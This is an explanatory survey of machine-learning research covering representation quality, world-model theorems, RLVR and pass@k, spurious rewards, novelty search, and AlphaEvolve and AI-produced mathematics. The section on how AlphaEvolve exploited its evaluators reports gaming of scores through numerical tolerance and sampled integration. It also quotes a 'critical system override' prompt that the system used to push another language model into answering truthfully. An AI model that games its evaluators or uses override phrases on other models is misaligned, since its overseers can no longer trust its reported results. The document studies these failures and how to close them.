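*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the assumption that a network with good outputs must have a good internal representation. The paper compares networks that draw the same picture but were produced differently. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site made variations by altering the small networks that drew them. Nobody set a target in advance. The researchers used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same pictures.

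The Picbreeder networks and the trained ones produced matching outputs, but only the Picbreeder networks were orderly inside. The paper calls the disorder in the trained networks a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. A date program with both faults could still pass every test before anyone tried to change it. If it contained twelve copies of the leap-year rule, one for each month, a programmer correcting the rule would have to find all twelve. If one copy also set the currency format, the correction might change prices.

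*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) likewise argues that disorder inside a neural network is largely invisible as long as people judge the network on familiar data. Visitors to the website Picbreeder kept turning pictures into new ones, which may have favoured networks that were easy to modify, whereas ordinary training only required a network to match one fixed picture. These small networks each draw one image, so it is still a hypothesis that large language models have the same problem. Ordinary training can also produce orderly representations. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which proposes an additional training objective to encourage them, treats grokking in modular arithmetic as strong evidence of a good representation.

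### When does competence require a model of the world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have a recoverable model of its environment. This world model is an estimate of how likely each action in each situation is to lead to each possible next situation.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and with probabilities that don't change over time. The agent observes the situation fully and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can then estimate each probability p with an error of at most

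√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices. Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door 30% of the time, and the observer wants to find that percentage from the robot's behaviour alone. The observer sets a goal for the robot. With its first action, the robot must commit to one of two outcomes over 100 presses, either that the door opens at most 40 times or that it opens more than 40 times, and it achieves the goal if that outcome occurs. A competent robot chooses "at most 40". The observer then lowers the threshold until the robot switches to "more than", which happens near 30, and so learns that the door opens about 30% of the time.

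With a perfect agent and goals of 100 steps, the bound on the error is about 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the bound rises to 0.09. With goals of 10,000 steps, even this weaker agent must encode the probability to within 0.01. Greater competence and longer goals both require a more accurate model, though halving the bound takes goals about four times as long. The model can still be inaccurate for rare events, because for something that happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at 100 steps is more than four times the probability.

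Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that only has to achieve its goal with its next action can act perfectly without encoding any of the probabilities that its actions will succeed. Suppose a robot must open a door on its first press and has two buttons to choose from. It should press the first button whether the two work 90% and 20% of the time or 51% and 50% of the time. A robot that always presses the first button therefore acts perfectly in both cases, and its behaviour doesn't show which case it is in.

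They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or observe only part of their environment. But there are exceptions. For example, if every situation looks the same to the agent, it may have no use for the probabilities, and nobody can recover them from its behaviour.

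*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. An agent can use a falling barometer to plan for a storm without knowing whether one causes the other. But if somebody tampers with the barometer, an agent that thinks barometers cause storms will prepare for the wrong weather.

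### Back to the planets

The orbit model was trained on millions of different solar systems but had only one task, predicting the next position, which it could do in every system by continuing the curve. Further training on that task would only have made it continue curves more accurately. In the taxi and Othello studies, the task was the same for every model, but the range of circumstances differed. Random walks and random games repeatedly put the models in situations where memorised habits of good driving or good play did not help.

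Varied tasks or circumstances therefore help only if they depend on the structure in question. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses a small set of goals, each chosen so that the right decision depends on an unknown probability. A thousand Othello tasks that depended only on the legal moves would not require a model to represent the rest of the board.

In the orbit case, a suitable task would be to predict a planet's path after a rocket has pushed it. The old ellipse would no longer predict the path, so a model would need to calculate how force changes motion. None of these studies tried this. Adding tasks isn't the only way to get a model to represent force, since Liu and colleagues did it by withholding the long record of positions.

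The theorem wouldn't guarantee that an agent learns Newton's law, even if the agent steered planets. It guarantees only accurate probabilities of what happens next, and the orbit model already predicted positions very accurately. An agent could in principle encode all those probabilities as a huge collection of special cases, like the date program with twelve leap-year rules. Whether a network learns the compact law also depends on its design and training.

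A model can learn a great deal and still not do what its designer wants. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a forum essay, argues that a network trained to predict every recorded chess game learns to imitate weak players as well as strong ones. The essay offers no experiments, but the taxi models illustrate its point. The model with the better map of Manhattan had learned from random walks, so it wandered and often drove past its destination before turning back. Beckmann and colleagues found that adjusting a single direction in the model's internal activity made it take nearly the shortest route.

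## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers add new ability?

A small adjustment was enough to make the taxi model drive efficiently with the map it already had. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind many recent gains in mathematics and programming, may work similarly. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

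The method replaces the learned reward model with a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer. It usually starts from a *base model*, which has learned mainly by predicting text, and repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight.
2. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives a score of 1 or 0.
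3. Training makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.

In GRPO, a widely used version, each push is the solution's score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of the eight solutions are right, each right one gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

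### What can a verifier get wrong?

*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that flattery doesn't affect the results of a program that runs tests. Training can, however, find the gaps in a learned reward model. Using such a program instead of a reward model removes much of the specification error in RLHF, but only for tasks that a program can check, which excludes most open-ended advice.

Verifiers also make mistakes. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), both rule-based checkers and small models used as verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Even with a perfect verifier, sampling error remains because the developer has a limited number of problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained with feedback from a program that checks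 proofs about code. The model's training score kept improving after its score on held-out problems had stopped improving, which is a sign of overfitting.

A more basic problem is that the verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a bad argument that happens to reach the right number gets full marks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that training tends to favour sound reasoning anyway. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average score is then 0.26. Sound solutions score 0.64 above that on average and flawed ones 0.16 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

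The argument assumes only that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. But when a particular flawed method reliably gives the right answer, the score does not penalise it. In the paper's training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of its reasoning was still flawed.

### One attempt or 256

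Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A hypothetical base model that solves every problem with probability 0.02 on each attempt has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of about 99%. A trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% on both. The trained model is far better for someone who needs one answer. The base model scores higher from 46 attempts onwards, so it could be more useful to someone who can check every attempt with a verifier.

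Many researchers treat pass@k at large k as a measure of what a model can solve at all, and pass@1 as a measure of how reliably it does so. If RLVR only made existing solutions more likely, it would raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 roughly unchanged.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained with RLVR, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, one of the six, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was similar for coding and for mathematics with pictures.

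They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 new ones of the same kind.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps helped almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. So the later training mostly overfitted, even though it used answers a program could check. The early loss of coverage is less clear, because three of the six training algorithms Yue and colleagues compared left pass@256 on new problems slightly above the base model's.

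On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were as predictable to the base model as its own more typical solutions. They concluded that RLVR had added no new reasoning, though they tested predictability on only two problems.

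By contrast, a student model trained on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation, stayed well above its base model at every k. Those solutions contain steps that the student might never have tried, which a verifier can't supply because it only marks what the student has already written.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which outputs a model gave but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports Yue and colleagues' view, at least for arithmetic.

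### Does a lucky guess count?

A large k gives a model many chances to be right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Language models don't guess that blindly, but a model that often guesses plausible numbers could have a high pass@k without being able to solve many of the problems.

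Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had another language model judge the reasoning several times per solution, and checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data was collected. The two models differed little on two easier collections, and the trained model did no better on Minerva, which has many physics problems that the training didn't cover.

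To check whether a base model's correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems it sometimes solved. The model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a collection of school mathematics and, excluding one unclear case, for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. These are small numbers, but they show that the base model's rare successes weren't all luck. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in coding, where a program has to pass every test. However, Wen, Liu and colleagues cite another team's paper, AceReason-Nemotron, which found that RLVR did improve pass@k up to 1,024, with a lasting gap on recent coding problems.

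The judge in Wen, Liu and colleagues' experiment was a reasoning model, so it may have favoured solutions written in the trained model's style. With that caveat, the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Base models can produce sound solutions to many hard problems, but allowing many attempts per problem (large k) somewhat overstates their ability.

### Rewards that contain no information

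If RLVR mostly brings out what a model already knows, it might work even when the rewards are wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which it scored 49.4% before training.

| What training rewarded | Change in accuracy |
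|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| Solutions chosen by a coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 points |

Random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and often made them worse. They helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, where rewards for anything other than correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

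Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote its mathematics as code, although it couldn't run the code. Answers written this way were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for other answers. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. This increase can't fully explain the gain from random rewards. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have raised overall accuracy only from 49.4% to 57.6%, much less than random rewards did.

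Random rewards can change a model because of clipping, a safeguard meant to limit how far one round of training can move each token's probability, typically to 20% above or below its old value. When random rewards push a probability past either limit, clipping's net effect is to pull it back. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the token can only cross the lower limit, and clipping can only pull it up. Tokens that were already very likely therefore become more likely, whichever answers were rewarded.

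Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) suspected that the likely tokens were often remembered answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a collection published after its release, which strongly suggests that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data.

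They then trained and tested Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily raised its performance, random rewards had no reliable effect, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. The correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, so it was more informative than an ordinary verifier. Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the required format. Without the usual chat formatting, the untrained model already did about as well as the trained one.

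Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to how random rewards change the variety of a model's outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys the debate and reports an argument that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that random rewards can also help strong models outside the Qwen family. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that the effect depends on how much text a model has already learned from. Early versions of a model barely improved under any reward, later versions improved only under correct rewards, and some reached high accuracy under random rewards only after a further stage of training.

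The later version of *Spurious Rewards* says that such gains need not reflect real improvement, and recommends using random rewards as a control in other experiments. Leaked problems also complicate the results at large k, since a base model that has seen a solution may well reproduce it at least once in 256 attempts.

### How training loses rare solutions

Training can lower pass@256 because it reinforces whatever the model already does most. Suppose a model uses method A in 90% of its attempts and method B in the other 10%. Method A solves 60% of problems, and method B solves only the other 40%. Pass@1 is 58%, and pass@256 is nearly 100%. Method A earns more reward, so training raises its share of attempts to 99.9%. Pass@1 rises slightly, to 60%, but pass@256 drops to about 69% because the model now almost never tries method B, which 40% of the problems need.

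In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argued that most training steps are of this unhelpful kind. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already so close to 100% that more practice can't raise it, but can still make the model's solutions less varied. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the same problems. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two difficult problem collections rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

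They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though a larger number became unsolvable. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of these problems would therefore have looked newly solvable even without training.

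Chen and colleagues provided better evidence with a more direct experiment, training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. On difficult problem sets, the trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's. Pass@256 fell more when the model trained on problems it already solved more often. A decline in overall pass@256 can therefore hide real gains.

One way to preserve variety is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for varied outputs. It might keep method B in use, but it also rewards varied nonsense, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* cautions that it can't replace an informative reward. In Yue and colleagues' tests, making a trained model's outputs more random recovered only part of the loss. Penalising KL divergence from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

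Another approach is to reward a group of k attempts if any of them succeeds. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, a small rise in p raises the objective by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that rise. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is close to zero, 1.5 when p is 2%, and about 0.0005 when p is 5%. Nearly all the pressure therefore falls on problems the model hardly ever solves. Chen and colleagues' own method has a similar aim, and directs training using an estimate of how much each problem could still add to what the model can solve.

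Preserving the abilities a model already has may matter even more than adding new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects problems the base model can solve only occasionally, and most of the method's benefit came from keeping those problems solvable. The tests covered one model family and two sets of mathematics problems.

### Which problems can still teach the model something?

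A model has the most to learn from the hardest problems, but they seldom produce any training signal. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight attempts will include at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, only 0.8% will. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. All four failed without ever receiving a reward, even though two of them ran for about five times as long. When the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, all four methods solved the task.

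Chen and colleagues' model could learn from problems where every attempt failed because their scoring gave each wrong answer −1 instead of comparing it with the group's average. The model could then move away from its mistakes. But *AGPO* (2026) notes that this works by elimination, so the model must already have learned roughly what a right answer looks like.

A curriculum can supply easier steps towards a hard problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what each of five models could solve. They then gave each model a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process twice. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5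 points. This shows that a few dozen examples can help a model solve new problems, which a verifier can then be used to train it on. It doesn't show that a verifier alone would have been enough, because the worked solutions added new information.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested when reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, using experiments that also controlled what the model learned beforehand. Pass@128 improved only if the earlier training had covered the task lightly and the new problems were difficult for the model but within reach. Pretraining covers competition mathematics and standard coding problems well, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw so little expansion there. Wu and colleagues' random arithmetic problems fit these conditions better. Qwen could do single steps accurately but was much worse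 at long calculations, and training on correct rewards took it past the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Llama, which was weaker at arithmetic, didn't get that far.

Longer training may also help if the problems are varied enough. ProRL (2025), which introduced a method of prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that new patterns of reasoning emerged, and suggested that earlier experiments had kept to a single subject and stopped too soon. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues, the paper also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Chen and colleagues made 20 training passes through one set of mathematics problems, and their results suggest that longer training is not enough by itself.

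When a model keeps practising problems it can already solve, added training therefore mostly improves reliability. Training can extend what the model solves when the problems are slightly harder than those it usually solves, it succeeds at them at least occasionally, and training doesn't eliminate its rarer methods. Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them in the Qwen family, and Shao and colleagues limited their conclusion to the amounts of computing used in open-source training. A large developer can run many more attempts per problem, which makes some apparently hopeless problems usable for training. It can also keep replacing problems the model has mastered with harder ones and their answers, but then the training signal is no longer fixed.

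## Can hard search against a score produce discoveries?

A verifier that only marks answers right or wrong gives a model no guidance on problems it never solves. One remedy is a partial-credit score that rises as the model gets closer to a solution. But Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that such a score can prevent a search from reaching its objective.

### The dead end beside the goal

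Their best-known example was a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm tested a population of small networks that steered the robot, then made the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. The obvious score was how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. In the hard version of the maze, a wall separated the goal from a dead end right beside it. A robot in the dead end scored well, and going back the way it came to reach the goal would have lowered its score, so selection kept favouring networks that drove into the dead end.

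Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal and rewards a robot for ending up where few others have. Take the distances d₁ to dₖ from the robot's final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, including a record of earlier ones. The score is

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Suppose k = 3. A robot in the crowded dead end might be 1, 1 and 4 centimetres from its three nearest neighbours and score 2. The first robot to get round a new corner might be 20, 25 and 30 centimetres from its nearest neighbours and score 25, even if it is further from the goal. Once others follow it there, reaching that corner scores less and the search moves on.

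In the hard maze, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, and search by distance reached it in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4 runs, so using the distance score was no better than using no score.

The robots in the dead end were stuck rather than over-optimising, since their performance at the real task never fell. Lehman and Stanley removed the partial credit, but *novelty search* still needed a way to recognise success, because the run stopped when a robot reached the goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* extends the argument beyond mazes. It claims that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its score becomes along the way, because the early steps towards a distant goal may look nothing like the goal.

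But novelty is a poor guide when there are too many possible behaviours to explore. A maze with 100 distinguishable places to stop is small enough to explore completely. If ten measurements describe a robot's behaviour and each can take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ possible behaviours, nearly all of them useless. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project, tested mazes without outer walls, where a robot can keep finding new places by driving away. Novelty search could struggle to find a solution there in reasonable time, and a blend of novelty and distance worked better than either alone. This is slight evidence, but the problem is not limited to mazes.

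### Searching for programs

The strongest cases for search against a score come from mathematics. FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, combine evolution with a language model in a loop:

1. A person writes a simple starting program and an evaluator, which gives any result a score.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
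3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores what they produce.
4. The highest-scoring programs become the parents of the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why it helps to search for programs that generate mathematical objects instead of searching for the objects directly. Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four. The 1,225 possible links give about 10³⁶⁹ possible networks, most of them with no pattern. The best one is highly symmetrical, and a short program can generate it. Searching among short programs therefore favours structured objects like this one.

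*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that FunSearch found larger cap sets than anyone had before, as well as better rules for packing items into bins. (A cap set is a set of points, in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three on a line.) FunSearch altered a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models, and larger models didn't help. AlphaEvolve can alter files of several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from better models.

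Georgiev and his co-authors, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some already solved and some open. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. One improvement concerned how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The record had been 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The true maximum is unknown and could be as high as 868. Gómez-Serrano, one of the co-authors, told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that his team needed only a day or two, despite not being experts in many of the fields.

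Some of AlphaEvolve's gains came from information people added to its instructions, while the scoring stayed the same. In a problem about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a whole range, it couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 on its own (lower is better). After the researchers showed it code for a known type of construction, it reached 2.6390. On another problem, it found much better constructions once they told it how good a solution was possible, without saying how to find one. Georgiev and colleagues reported that it always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

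They concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of existing mathematics, where the difficulty is the time it takes to find the right combination of standard ideas. They did not think it was suited to problems that need a deep new idea. It found no counterexample to any major conjecture it tried, though that may be because the conjectures are true.

### How AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluators

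One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost exactly the same place, so the evaluator treated their distances as equal. Tao's post *math discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system as extremely good at finding exploits like this.

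The first problem the team tried went wrong because of how the evaluator measured areas. A computer typically estimates the area under a curve from its height at a limited number of points. For example, a curve that is zero everywhere except for extremely thin spikes of height 1 at exactly those points has a true area of almost zero, but the computer's estimate is the same as for a solid block of height 1. AlphaEvolve kept proposing highly irregular functions that exploited this method, and their scores were impossibly high.

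In a logic puzzle whose characters were played by a less capable language model, the system bypassed the puzzle itself. A reader of Tao's post quoted the winning question, in which the system told the model that a "critical system override" was in effect and that it must now answer truthfully.

These are specification errors, since more computing would only have produced more polished exploits. The remedy is to change the evaluator or narrow what the system may propose. Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance that the polygon depended on. The team had not retried its first problem, but wrote that it would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. Where the evaluator has to approximate, it can assume the worst case. In the moving sofa problem, the goal is to find the largest sofa that can go round a corner in a corridor. A sofa that fits at each of a hundred checked moments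 might still cut through the wall between those moments, so the team counted only the parts that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best possible sofa and found new designs for a three-dimensional version. Tao wrote that designing such evaluators takes a non-trivial amount of human effort.

Strict evaluators are often slow, which limits how much a system can search. For one problem, the team compared a fast evaluator that had rounding errors with a slower one that used exact fractions. One compromise is to search with the fast evaluator and recheck the winners with the exact one. This works because a mathematical construction can be checked regardless of how it was found. But if most of the winners are exploits, the recheck rejects them and the search that produced them is wasted.

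The exploits in these examples were easy to notice because they produced absurd scores or shapes. An exploit that raised the score by a fraction of a per cent would have looked like one of the 23 genuine improvements until somebody checked it exactly.

### When a computer checks every step

Formal proof leaves much less room for false success. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check each step against the rules of logic. A gap in the argument makes the check fail, however convincing the text sounds. In one project, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof that it worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

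Lean can't check whether a statement is the one people care about. If someone states the polygon problem in Lean but forgets to require that the corners be different points, Lean will accept a proof that puts them all in one place. So someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, one with a sign error in its proof and two that relied on that proof, and revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's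 *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found these problems in an internal audit, and a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results had appeared without full verification.

Seventeen corrections in 722 manuscripts is about 2.4%, but this isn't an error rate, because it reflects only what one company found in a day. For a result with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim, that the result is new, and that it matters. For the other results, someone also has to check the argument.

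The scale of the search makes that last check more important. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, proves 300 of them correctly and writes plausible but wrong proofs for the other 3,700. Reviewers who catch 95% of the wrong proofs would still let 185 through, so 38% of the accepted results would be false. The same reviewers would rarely accept a false proof if most of the proofs they saw were correct. An exact checker doesn't have this problem, however many attempts the developer makes.

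Engadget wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed the findings and that the mathematical community had not confirmed the major claims. OpenAI said that the model had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Even a valid proof doesn't show how much help the model had in finding it.

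Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show that the theorem is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The solutions were genuine but came from existing papers, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. A website had listed the problems as open because its owner didn't know of those papers. Finding the papers was useful, but a Lean check of every solution wouldn't have revealed that the solutions were already published.

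### Is a correct answer an insight?

Chess endgame tables show that answers can be correct without being explained. A program starts from every possible checkmate with a few pieces and works backwards. It marks every position from which a player can force one of those checkmates in one move, then in two, and so on until it can mark no more. The finished table gives a perfect answer for every position with up to seven pieces, including some wins that take more than 500 moves. It contains no explanation of the moves in those longest wins, and no grandmaster can explain most of them.

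Such a table can't overfit, because it includes every position of the kind it covers, like a date program that stores the answer for every possible pair of dates. But it does badly on two of the three tests of insight, because the program has to build a new table if the rules change or someone adds an eighth piece. Reuse is harder to judge. The table contains only answers for individual positions, but people have worked out some general facts from them. For example, they learned that two bishops can usually beat a lone knight, even against a defence that chess books had considered sound for more than a century.

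Several of AlphaEvolve's results are like entries in such a table. For one inequality, it raised a bound from 0.8892 to 0.961 using a function made of 50,000 steps, so irregular that the researchers found it difficult to draw. The improvement is real and anyone can check it, but there is little to learn from it.

One of AlphaEvolve's worse results was more useful. The problem was to find small sets of points with a certain geometric property in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve removed complicated curved surfaces from the whole space, and Tao later realised that removing points at random would have done better. AlphaEvolve's construction would have been a failure by its score alone, but it suggested combining the two ideas, and the combination beat both. Tao proved the result himself for a separate paper.

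How the researchers set up the search also affected whether the result could generalise. When they wanted a construction that works for every size of a problem, they scored each program on many sizes at once. The system produced more general programs when they showed it its best earlier solutions only for small sizes, instead of giving it as much data as possible. With fewer stored solutions to imitate, it was more likely to find the general pattern.

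Mathematicians have raised the same question about longer proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports doubts about whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to understand and build on. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the October papers, on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This is only one reader's reaction to one paper. A model could also write the proof up more clearly later, whereas an endgame table has no hidden argument to write up.

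A counterexample can explain even less than a proof. In *Brute intelligence*, benn recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's models to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that whenever a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. Mathematicians can check a counterexample by computing the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then showing that two different inputs give the same output. According to the essay, Tao wrote that the example "appears like a massive miracle". The calculation settles the conjecture but doesn't explain why the example exists. If mathematicians work that out, the explanation may matter more to them than the counterexample.

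### Research that no program can check

Most research has no evaluator like AlphaEvolve's. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for each question. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the papers Claude wrote.

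The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial data sets, and dropped them when the results were poor. In one paper, the agents concluded from a few failed signals that no such signal exists.

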